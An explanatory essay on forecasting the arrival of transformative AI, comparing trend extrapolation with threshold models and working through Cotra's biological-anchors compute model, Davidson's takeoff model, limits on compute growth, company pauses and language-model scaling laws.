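# Whether transformative AI can be forecast from scaling trends or threshold models

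## What is being forecast, and two ways to forecast it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most forecasts of its arrival use one of two methods. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to something researchers have measured for years, such as the computing power used to train AI models, and extends it to the level the forecaster thinks is enough. A threshold model describes a system that changes little until some quantity passes a critical value, after which it behaves in a qualitatively different way. If AI progress or society's response to it has such a threshold, a curve fitted to data from before the change may not help much in predicting when the change will happen.

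### The date depends on the target

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that drives a transition "comparable to the industrial revolution". He conceded that this phrase leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could be surveillance, weapons or other AI-centred technology that drives the transition itself. He noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

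Readers kept underestimating the size of the change he had in mind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, his colleague Muehlhauser (2019) charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They shifted far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars, so the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something far smaller. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) objected that it was still far from obvious what would count as a comparable change. The objection is a good one, because nobody can check a forecast of an event defined only by its resemblance to an earlier one.

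Forecasters therefore pick stand-ins that are easier to recognise, but the dates forecast for them are decades apart. One of the nearest is the automated coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median date for it at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. By November both men expected a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", sooner than that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, judged that an AI good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human research team working without AI would probably arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance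 of that at somewhat under half.

AI that matches professionals at most work is a broader target. Lifland and his co-authors gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Surveys of AI researchers have produced much later dates, though the latest large one predates the models of the past three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review that language models drafted and the human authors checked. It reports a 2023 survey with a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years between phrases that sound similar. The review describes "high-level machine intelligence" both as machines outperforming humans at every task and as machines doing most professions as well as a typical human.

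Economic growth is the most demanding target. Forecasters often define "transformative" as a tenfold acceleration of growth, which from today's rates would mean 20 or 30% a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes one of its scenarios from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks 30% is possible by the end of the decade, compared with a historical trend of about 2%. Most economists doubt growth will be that fast. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the public, and the median forecast in every group was for US gross domestic product to grow 2.5% a year. The researchers also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while matching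 people's current cost and reliability. Economists gave that scenario an average probability of 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If it happened, they expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050.

That scenario would very likely pass Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages by 2030, but if the economists are right about growth, it would still fail the growth test twenty years later. Two forecasters who agreed on every fact about AI could therefore give dates more than twenty years apart if they used different tests. Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern among experts, whose disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

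Part of the gap is delay. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They note that electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. The changes may also come in an unexpected order. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts a path on which AI changes little until a sudden burst of self-improvement with one on which it transforms the economy first, so that the burst happens in a very different world. A single date for "transformative AI" doesn't show which of these the forecaster has in mind.

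### Compute, efficiency and doubling times

Most trend forecasts start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers also learn to do more with each operation. Algorithmic efficiency, in the sense of *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), is higher when a model needs less training compute to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

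Suppose a company trains this year's model with four times the compute of last year's, and better methods have halved the compute needed for any given performance. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 4 × 2 = 8. That is three doublings in twelve months, or a doubling time of four months. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same, and it appears as a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis goes up in equal multiples. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* in a period *t* has a doubling time of *t* × ln 2 / ln *g*. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in about 28 years, and one growing at 30% a year doubles in a little over two and a half years.

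The historical figures are much larger than those in the example. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. The result was a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, or nearly 23 doublings in about six years.

If effective compute doubles every four months, a forecaster who underestimates the amount required by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, will predict a date only about thirteen months too early. Errors in the growth rate matter far more because they compound. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better training methods alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over five years, that means an 18-fold gain at the slow end of the interval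 and about a 10,000-fold gain at the fast end. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates a doubling every nine months for image recognition, with an even wider interval.

There may not be a single rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some innovations help more when a developer has more compute, and that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. This evidence suggests that effective compute is a useful summary but shouldn't be treated as a physical constant, since a small developer and a large one could gain different amounts from the same new method.

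### How a threshold model works

A threshold model has a quantity that changes slowly, a critical value of that quantity, and a feedback loop that takes over once the quantity passes that value. Epidemics are the simplest example. If each infected person infects *R* others on average, one imported case leads to *R* more, those lead to *R*² more, and so on. As long as *R* is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − *R*), which is 2 cases at *R* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, and 100 at 0.99. At 1.01 the sum has no limit, and an outbreak that takes hold continues until it runs short of people to infect. Because infections cause more infections, even if *R* has risen by the same small amount every month, the step that takes it past 1 is the one that lets an outbreak keep growing instead of dying out.

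In a town where people fall ill only from a contaminated well, and where one per cent more contamination makes one per cent more people ill, cases rise smoothly with contamination. Last year's case numbers are then a decent guide to next year's. In the epidemic they are a bad guide. As *R* climbs from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected total rises from 2 cases to 2.5, and anyone extending that line would predict few cases for the next decade.

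But someone who could measure *R* directly, and saw it rise from 0.5 by 0.05 a month, could forecast that it would reach 1 in ten months. A threshold model can therefore give a date, provided its slow quantity can be measured and follows a trend. Much of the disagreement over the two methods is about which curve to extend and whether anyone has the data to draw it.

Writers on AI often call such jumps phase transitions. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the collective state of a system at a critical value, as when water at sea-level pressure boils at 100 °C. The change is sharp because an enormous number of parts interact, by rules that physicists know, and it is more gradual in a small system. A glass of water holds more than a million billion billion molecules, while the AI industry has a handful of leading companies, and nobody knows the rules by which they interact.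 Outside physics the term is an analogy, and anyone who uses it needs separate evidence for the quantity, the critical value and the feedback.

"Threshold" is even more confusing because it has at least three uses in this debate. Often it just means a level on a curve. Convergence Analysis, a research group, writes of the "threshold of transformative AI", where transformative AI is AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society. Karnofsky's half of world wages is also a level of this kind. A smooth trend can cross such a level without anything unusual happening at that point, so this kind of threshold is a target for trend extrapolation rather than an alternative to it.

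A threshold can also be a feedback strength above which growth amplifies itself, like *R* = 1. Karger and colleagues cite theoretical work by Trammell and Korinek in which AI automates both production and research, capital and ideas increase each other, and growth could speed up without settling at a steady rate. A similar condition may apply to AI research done by AI systems. In the study of groups, a threshold is the share of members, whether firms, voters or governments, beyond which the rest follow because each was waiting for enough others to move. Self-amplifying growth and critical mass do compete with trend extrapolation, because in both, a steady input can produce a break in the trend that earlier data do not show.

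Some threshold arguments concern public and political attention. Others concern "relational stability", roughly whether agreements and working relationships hold under strain. AI forecasting has no agreed definition of that phrase, so the only way to examine it is through worked-out models of cooperation and networks, where the quantities are defined.

### Tests for both methods

A forecasting method should give a date or be clearly presented as giving only a condition. Trend extrapolation yields a date once someone decides which point on the curve counts as arrival, but that decision is often a guess. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit that it is unclear what time horizon (the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled human) corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite value does. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required from three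 years to one because a new model had impressed him. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every four months, so this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Threshold models tend to give a condition without a date. For example, "growth runs away once feedback is strong enough" gives no date until somebody estimates the feedback and its trend.

Forecasters also need inputs they can measure beforehand. Training compute can be measured fairly well. Effective compute is harder to measure because, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead note, it has no value until someone chooses a measure of capability by which to call two models equal. Their preferred input, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, is harder still. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study but considered them too low, while staff at the AI company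 Anthropic reported 4 times on average. Kokotajlo settled on 2. The simple version of the forecast extrapolates the speed-up minus 1, which he estimates doubles every five months, so moving from the lowest of these figures to the highest shifts the date by more than two and a half years. Feedback strength is no easier to measure. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

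Finally, some possible result has to count against the method. One counted against the AI Futures Project's model in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimate implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance three months earlier. They said the model had been wrong and started looking for the reason. In the other direction, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes grew far more slowly from June to October than such forecasts implied. Both findings could be true, since they concern different companies and quantities, but each should lead forecasters to reconsider their forecasts.

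The AI Futures forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date doesn't refute them if governments or companies deliberately slowed development. Threshold claims are even harder to refute, because their defenders can always say that the critical value lies a little further on. A threshold claim can be refuted only if its author specifies the quantity and the critical value in advance, and accepts that the claim was wrong if the quantity passes that value and the behaviour stays the same.

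## Dating transformative AI by the compute it would need

A forecaster who knew how much compute it takes to train a transformative model, and how fast the supply of compute grows, could calculate when such a model could be trained. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, in which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated both quantities ("TAI" is transformative AI). According to a guide by the research group Epoch AI, she asked when a developer could first afford to train a single model whose copies would together be transformative. That date is a soft upper limit, because training one giant model is a brute-force route and transformative AI might well arrive some other way, such as through many smaller systems.

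### How much compute the model would need

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to produce one. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The blogger Scott Alexander gave the rough reasoning in *Biological Anchors* (2022): the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing counts as about one operation. Cotra took 10¹⁵ as her central figure and multiplied it by ten because she expected human designs to be somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. Her transformative model does 10¹⁶ operations per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person would in one second.

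Running such a model was not the obstacle. Alexander pointed out that a supercomputer in Japan could already do ten times as many operations per second. Training costs vastly more, because the model has to work through an enormous amount of data first. Cotra estimated that cost with a formula:

training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the number of operations per subjective second. *P* is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Cotra assumed the same ratio of operations to parameters as in existing neural networks, which put *P* at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. *K* and α come from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models, and together with *P* they give the number of training examples. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

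*H*, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A model learning to answer customer calls gets that feedback within seconds or minutes, but for a model learning how to master a new skill over several months, a single example might last months. Making *H* a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times more compute, and Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. She handled this by splitting the estimate into three "neural network anchors", with median horizons of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year.

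Cotra added three anchors that rely less on today's neural networks. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does while growing up, which comes to 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years). Cotra raised this a thousandfold because existing systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. She also removed the lowest values, reasoning that some company would already have paid for that much compute if it were enough. This raised the median to 10²⁸.

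For the genome anchor, she set the number of parameters at 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome, and assumed a horizon of years. The evolution anchor is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. She estimated about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution and a typical population of 10²¹ ancestors, each doing about as much computation as a nematode worm, or 10⁴ operations a second, for a total of about 10⁴¹ operations.

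*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that these numbers combine into a distribution spanning more than twenty orders of magnitude. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. The middle of the weighted distribution falls in the range of the medium-horizon anchor, around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

### From a requirement to a date

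In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. At that price a run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone could pay, so Cotra's date depends on three trends closing that gap. In Epoch AI's summary of her assumptions, better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years or so and level off after falling a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would reach about a billion dollars in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of the largest country's GDP. With those inputs Cotra got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

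Without the limits and the probability distributions, the calculation is:

years = log(required / available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Here "available" means the effective compute of today's largest training run, and the growth factor covers spending, chip prices and algorithms together. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. If a transformative model needs about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the gap is twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, closing the gap takes 12 / 0.556, or 21.6 years. At 10.7-fold a year, or 1.029 orders of magnitude, it takes 12 / 1.029, or 11.7 years.

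Both growth rates come from Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The first is the rate he says Cotra expected. The second is the rate later data support, which he took from a 2025 check by John Crox of a successor model by Tom Davidson. (Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of computing power alone, before any gain in efficiency. That is a different quantity with the same value.)

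The table applies the formula to each anchor's median, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Median FLOP required | Cotra's weight | Year reached at 3.6x | Year reached at 10.7x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
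| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – | – |

The anchors' dates are 23 years apart at the slower rate and only 12 or 13 years apart at the faster rate. The faster compute grows, the less the forecast date depends on whether brains, genomes or nematodes are the right comparison. At the measured rate in the table, developers passed the lifetime anchor's median around 2025, but no change comparable to the industrial revolution has followed. This is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra already doubted, and almost none against the others.

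The slower column still gives earlier dates than Cotra did. It puts her medium-horizon anchor at 2041, eleven years before her overall median of 2052. This is partly because 3.6 seems to overstate the growth she assumed. The rates Epoch AI lists for after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4 to 2.6 a year, and at 2.5 a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 30 years to close, until 2050. Her limits on spending and efficiency delay the higher anchors further. She therefore probably underestimated growth by even more than Alexander's comparison implies.

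### Why the growth rate was too low

Cotra did well on the inputs that looked hardest to predict. Alexander's review found that her estimates of willingness to spend and the price of computation were close, which means she more or less predicted the boom in data-centre construction. She left out the length of training runs, which developers have since extended. Her large mistake was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year. The later estimate is 200%, which means efficiency triples each year.

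Raising this input from 1.3 to 3.0, with the rest of the 3.6-fold rate unchanged, makes effective compute grow about 8.3-fold a year. The gap of twelve orders of magnitude then closes in about 13 years instead of 21.6. All the other corrections together shorten the estimate by less than a year and a half.

Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. They retrained six models published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. Across all six, the compute needed halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years. She argued that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could measure progress on training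 a transformative model, and that such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that her estimate was uncertain. She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main parts of her model, and she expected many readers to want a different number.

She made two separate errors: she slowed down the image-classifier rate, and she applied it to a much harder task. Without the slowdown, the example would take about 18 years, so her adjustment accounts for roughly three and a half years of the delay. The other five years come from the difference between image classifiers and frontier language models. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while the hardest tasks leave far more room for improvement. He cites later research in which measured progress varies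 tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

In 2022 Alexander tested Cotra's model by changing many inputs at once. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of his changes offset each other. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, with the compute needed halving every 1.5 years, but also slower improvement in chips, slower economic growth and a tenth of the spending by developers. Changing the inputs one at a time would have shown how much the date depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, guessed within two years of the report that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and chip prices instead of ranges.

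### Davidson's compute-centric model

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect until it is transformative, so earlier systems don't help developers build later ones. Davidson's 2023 model is also based on effective compute, but it lets partly capable AI speed up further AI development. According to Alexander's review, this change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

The model measures AI by the share of economic tasks it could do, weighted by their value in 2020. Davidson's central guess was that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another ten-thousandfold increase. As AI takes over more tasks, it contributes to research on chips and algorithms, and investors spend much more once they see what it could earn. Each doubling of research input gives 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so if research input grows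 2.4-fold a year, efficiency grows by 2.4^1.25, or about threefold. If AI makes research input grow faster, efficiency grows faster as a result.

The outcome is an ordinary trend for most of the period and something close to a threshold at the end. In Crox's updated version, AI barely speeds up progress until it can do most research tasks. Effective compute then grows more in the two years around full automation than in the previous ten. Extending the early part of that curve would get the start of the acceleration about right but miss the growth that follows.

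Crox's update is also the source of the claim that the corrected model points to 2030. Using the measured growth rates alone moved the date for AI able to automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000, based on an estimate that the AI of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He admitted that this estimate was hard to ground in data. Both changes together gave late 2028, and his average across several scenarios was 2030. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with the newer growth figures, but he omits the lower compute requirement, which accounts for about half of the shift.

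### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, thought the whole approach was unsound. According to Alexander, he distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm that could not be described as "algorithmic progress". Similarly, no amount of money would have bought an aeroplane in 1900, but buying one was easy in 1920, and it would be odd to call that change a gain in efficiency.

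Alexander replies that no such shift has happened. Scaling laws have mostly held, and he sees only two breaks in the trends: one in the growth of training runs around 2010, which Cotra already knew about, and one in time horizons around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. He considers the second break too small to count as a new paradigm.

A critic replying to Alexander in 2026 argued that this second break was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The critic estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress sped up anyway, because models now did more computation each time someone used them. Defenders of Cotra answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can only temporarily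 replace larger training runs.

The critic has a point, because the formula counts training compute and has no separate term for the ability a model gains by thinking longer. A forecaster can enter that gain as algorithmic efficiency, and the arithmetic still works. But if the efficiency term has to cover every surprise, forecasters must anticipate things nobody has invented yet, and they can't do that from past data on image classifiers.

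Another of Yudkowsky's arguments has held up better. If the existing approach would only succeed in the 2050s, he argued, researchers would have decades to look for a better one, so transformative AI should arrive earlier than Cotra's date whichever approach produces it. Alexander grants that this reasoning was basically right, even though deep learning seems to be approaching transformative AI without a new paradigm.

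The anchors attracted plenty of mockery, especially the nematodes. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one (a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days) barely changes the result. The same critic is unconvinced, arguing that if some of a method's estimates have nothing to do with how intelligence arose, the fact that they cancel is no reason to trust the others. This objection is fair up to a point, because averaging helps when errors are independent but does little for anchors that all rest on the idea that we can infer from biology how much compute machine learning needs.

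A later model from Epoch AI, the Direct Approach, replaces the biological anchors with neural scaling laws, which it uses to bound the required compute. It keeps the parts of the model that cover investment, chip prices and algorithmic progress. The date formula can therefore be used without biological anchors, but it still needs an estimate of the compute required.

The blogger Nostalgebraist made a different complaint, that Bio Anchors was an elaborate wrapper around Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computation. If computation keeps getting cheaper forever, developers can eventually afford any amount, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replied that this was only one of many background conditions, and that the model was useful because it estimated when the requirement would be met. But he credited Nostalgebraist with a point made almost in passing, that the result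 might depend on one or two poorly researched numbers, such as the one for algorithmic progress.

### Whether corrected inputs vindicate the model

Alexander finds the history encouraging. He writes that, with two inputs corrected, Cotra's 2020 model gives a forecast that would still look impressive six years later. A 2022 forecasting tournament offers some independent support. Even participants' upper estimates for the most expensive training run of 2025 were only about $70 million, though GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million that same year, in 2022. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025 was probably too high, but in 2020 she anticipated the growth in spending better than the participants did two years later.

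The case for vindication is weaker than it sounds, however, because 2030 hasn't happened yet. Alexander compares the corrected date with forecasters' current views, and many forecasters get their dates by extending the same trends, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. The data have refuted Cotra's growth rate but not the 2052 date, which is only five years later than the 2047 median for high-level machine intelligence in the survey that Sarma and colleagues report.

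Users can also easily get a preferred date out of the model. Kokotajlo recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet soon after it came out and getting a median of around 2030. Another commentator asked him why, if the method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. That may well be true, but a reader who sees only the final date can't tell whether the intuition or the estimate came first. Crox's 5,000-fold cut in the compute requirement raises the same problem.

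The formula is arithmetic, so only Cotra's assumptions can be wrong. She assumed that effective compute grows fairly steadily and that some stated amount of it is enough for transformative AI. Growth has been fairly steady so far, though much faster than she expected. The second assumption is almost untested, but continued growth would test it, because Cotra gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough. At 10.7x a year, effective compute would reach that level, 10⁴¹, in about 2037. If it does so without transformative AI in sight, her estimate of the requirement will have failed badly.

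### Whether compute growth can last

All this depends on growth continuing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) break the growth rate into three factors in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Better chips have increased compute per dollar about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these factors give 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to 10. They think growth could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds.

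Of the three parts, investment growth is the least secure. Investment growing 2.5-fold a year rises nearly a hundredfold in five years, so a company that spends a billion dollars on a training run today would spend close to a hundred billion in 2031. No industry can sustain that growth for long. Growth of 10.7x a year since 2020 would have covered about seven of the twelve orders of magnitude by the end of 2026. The remaining five would take a little under five years at the same rate, or about 7.7 years if investment stopped growing now while chips and algorithms kept improving. That would move the date only from 2031 to 2034.

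Crox expected money and power to become constraints around 2030. By then, he estimated, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train the next generation of models, and about as much again to run them for customers. For 2027 he predicted data centres costing around $10 billion and drawing hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. He thought energy supply could start to limit training runs at about 10²⁹ FLOP, chip production and a shortage of data at about 10³⁰, and delays in moving data within data centres at about 10³¹. Training GPT-4 took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. At 4x a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues give for the largest training runs, developers would reach the first of those limits in 2028 and the last in 2031. Crox assumed that growth would slow before then, so he expected most of the limits to matter only after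 2030. Slower growth in compute would probably also slow the rise in time horizons.

Physical limits of this kind would make algorithmic efficiency even more important. If training runs can't exceed 10³⁰ FLOP, the largest would be equivalent to Cotra's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP only if efficiency had improved 30,000-fold since 2020. That would take a little over nine years at 3x a year, or 39 years at Cotra's rate of 1.3x.

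Unfortunately, efficiency is also where the estimates are furthest apart:

- Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers improved about 1.7-fold a year.
- The later doubling times of nine months for image recognition and 8.4 months for language models work out at 2.5-fold and 2.7-fold.
- Genewein and colleagues use 3-fold for their own calculation and cite a newer estimate of about 6-fold, from research that compares recent models across many benchmarks.

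The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Matching a 2012 image classifier with less compute means catching up with old performance, whereas the newest estimate draws on models near the frontier. Some innovations have also been found to help large developers more than small ones, so a small experiment will miss part of the gain. Prices are no better as a guide. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of getting a fixed benchmark score from a commercial model has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year, but those falls also reflect competition between sellers and cheaper ways of running finished models. If hardware and investment keep growing as they have, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 15 years with efficiency gains of 1.7x a year, and just under nine with gains of 6x. Nobody has yet shown which rate applies to a model that could transform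 the economy.

### Pauses that the formula leaves out

Companies can also decide to stop, which the formula doesn't account for. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and shelved a planned release, and Anthropic also made pauses. Neither company had run out of money, chips or ideas. Forecasters take their growth rates mostly from a decade when the leading developers had little reason to hold back, so those rates may overstate growth in years when developers hold back.

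How much a pause would delay transformative AI depends on whether research stops along with compute growth. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs stays flat everywhere for six months while researchers keep improving algorithms at the usual rate. If compute normally grows 3.6x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, the industry ends the pause with 1.9 times less effective compute than it would have had, which puts it a little over three months behind. If research stops as well, the delay is the full six months. The actual delay would probably fall in between, since researchers need training runs to find out whether a new method works.

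A pause at one company matters less than that, because it holds back the frontier only if the company was ahead and nobody overtakes it in the meantime. If the company keeps buying chips while it waits, it can start again with a larger run than the one it stopped. If a company instead shelves a release, the model already exists, so the capability arrives on schedule, at least inside the company, and affects everyone else later. That delay moves the date for a forecaster who defines transformative AI by its effect on society, but not for one who, like Cotra, asks when a developer could afford to train the model.

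## From compute to abilities: scaling laws and sudden gains

Cotra's date depends on a figure for how much effective compute is enough, which can't be derived from data on chip prices or spending. The best-tested evidence on how compute affects performance comes from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that Cotra used to estimate how much training data her model would need. They forecast a model's prediction error well from its size, training data or training compute. Forecasting when a model will be able to do a particular job is much harder, and researchers still disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly or whether tests make gradual progress look sudden.

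### What ten times more compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the losses of more than 400 models:

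*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model trains on. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

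Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula after finding errors in the original fit. They got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies these values to Chinchilla, a model Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and to two larger models. Each tenfold increase in compute makes both the model and its training data about 3.2 times larger.

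| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Training with ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.053, or 2.7%. This removes about a third of the loss above the floor *E*, and the next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left. The model's typical probability for the correct token rises only from 13.9% to 14.6%, but these gains compound over a passage, so the larger model gives a typical 100-token passage nearly 200 times the probability that Chinchilla does. The formula doesn't show whether that difference lets the model debug a program or plan an experiment.

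### How the formula changed

The first widely used version came from OpenAI, where Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss fell smoothly as a power of model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Their compute formula implies that a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, much more than the 2.7% in the example, partly because the formula has no floor. They noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

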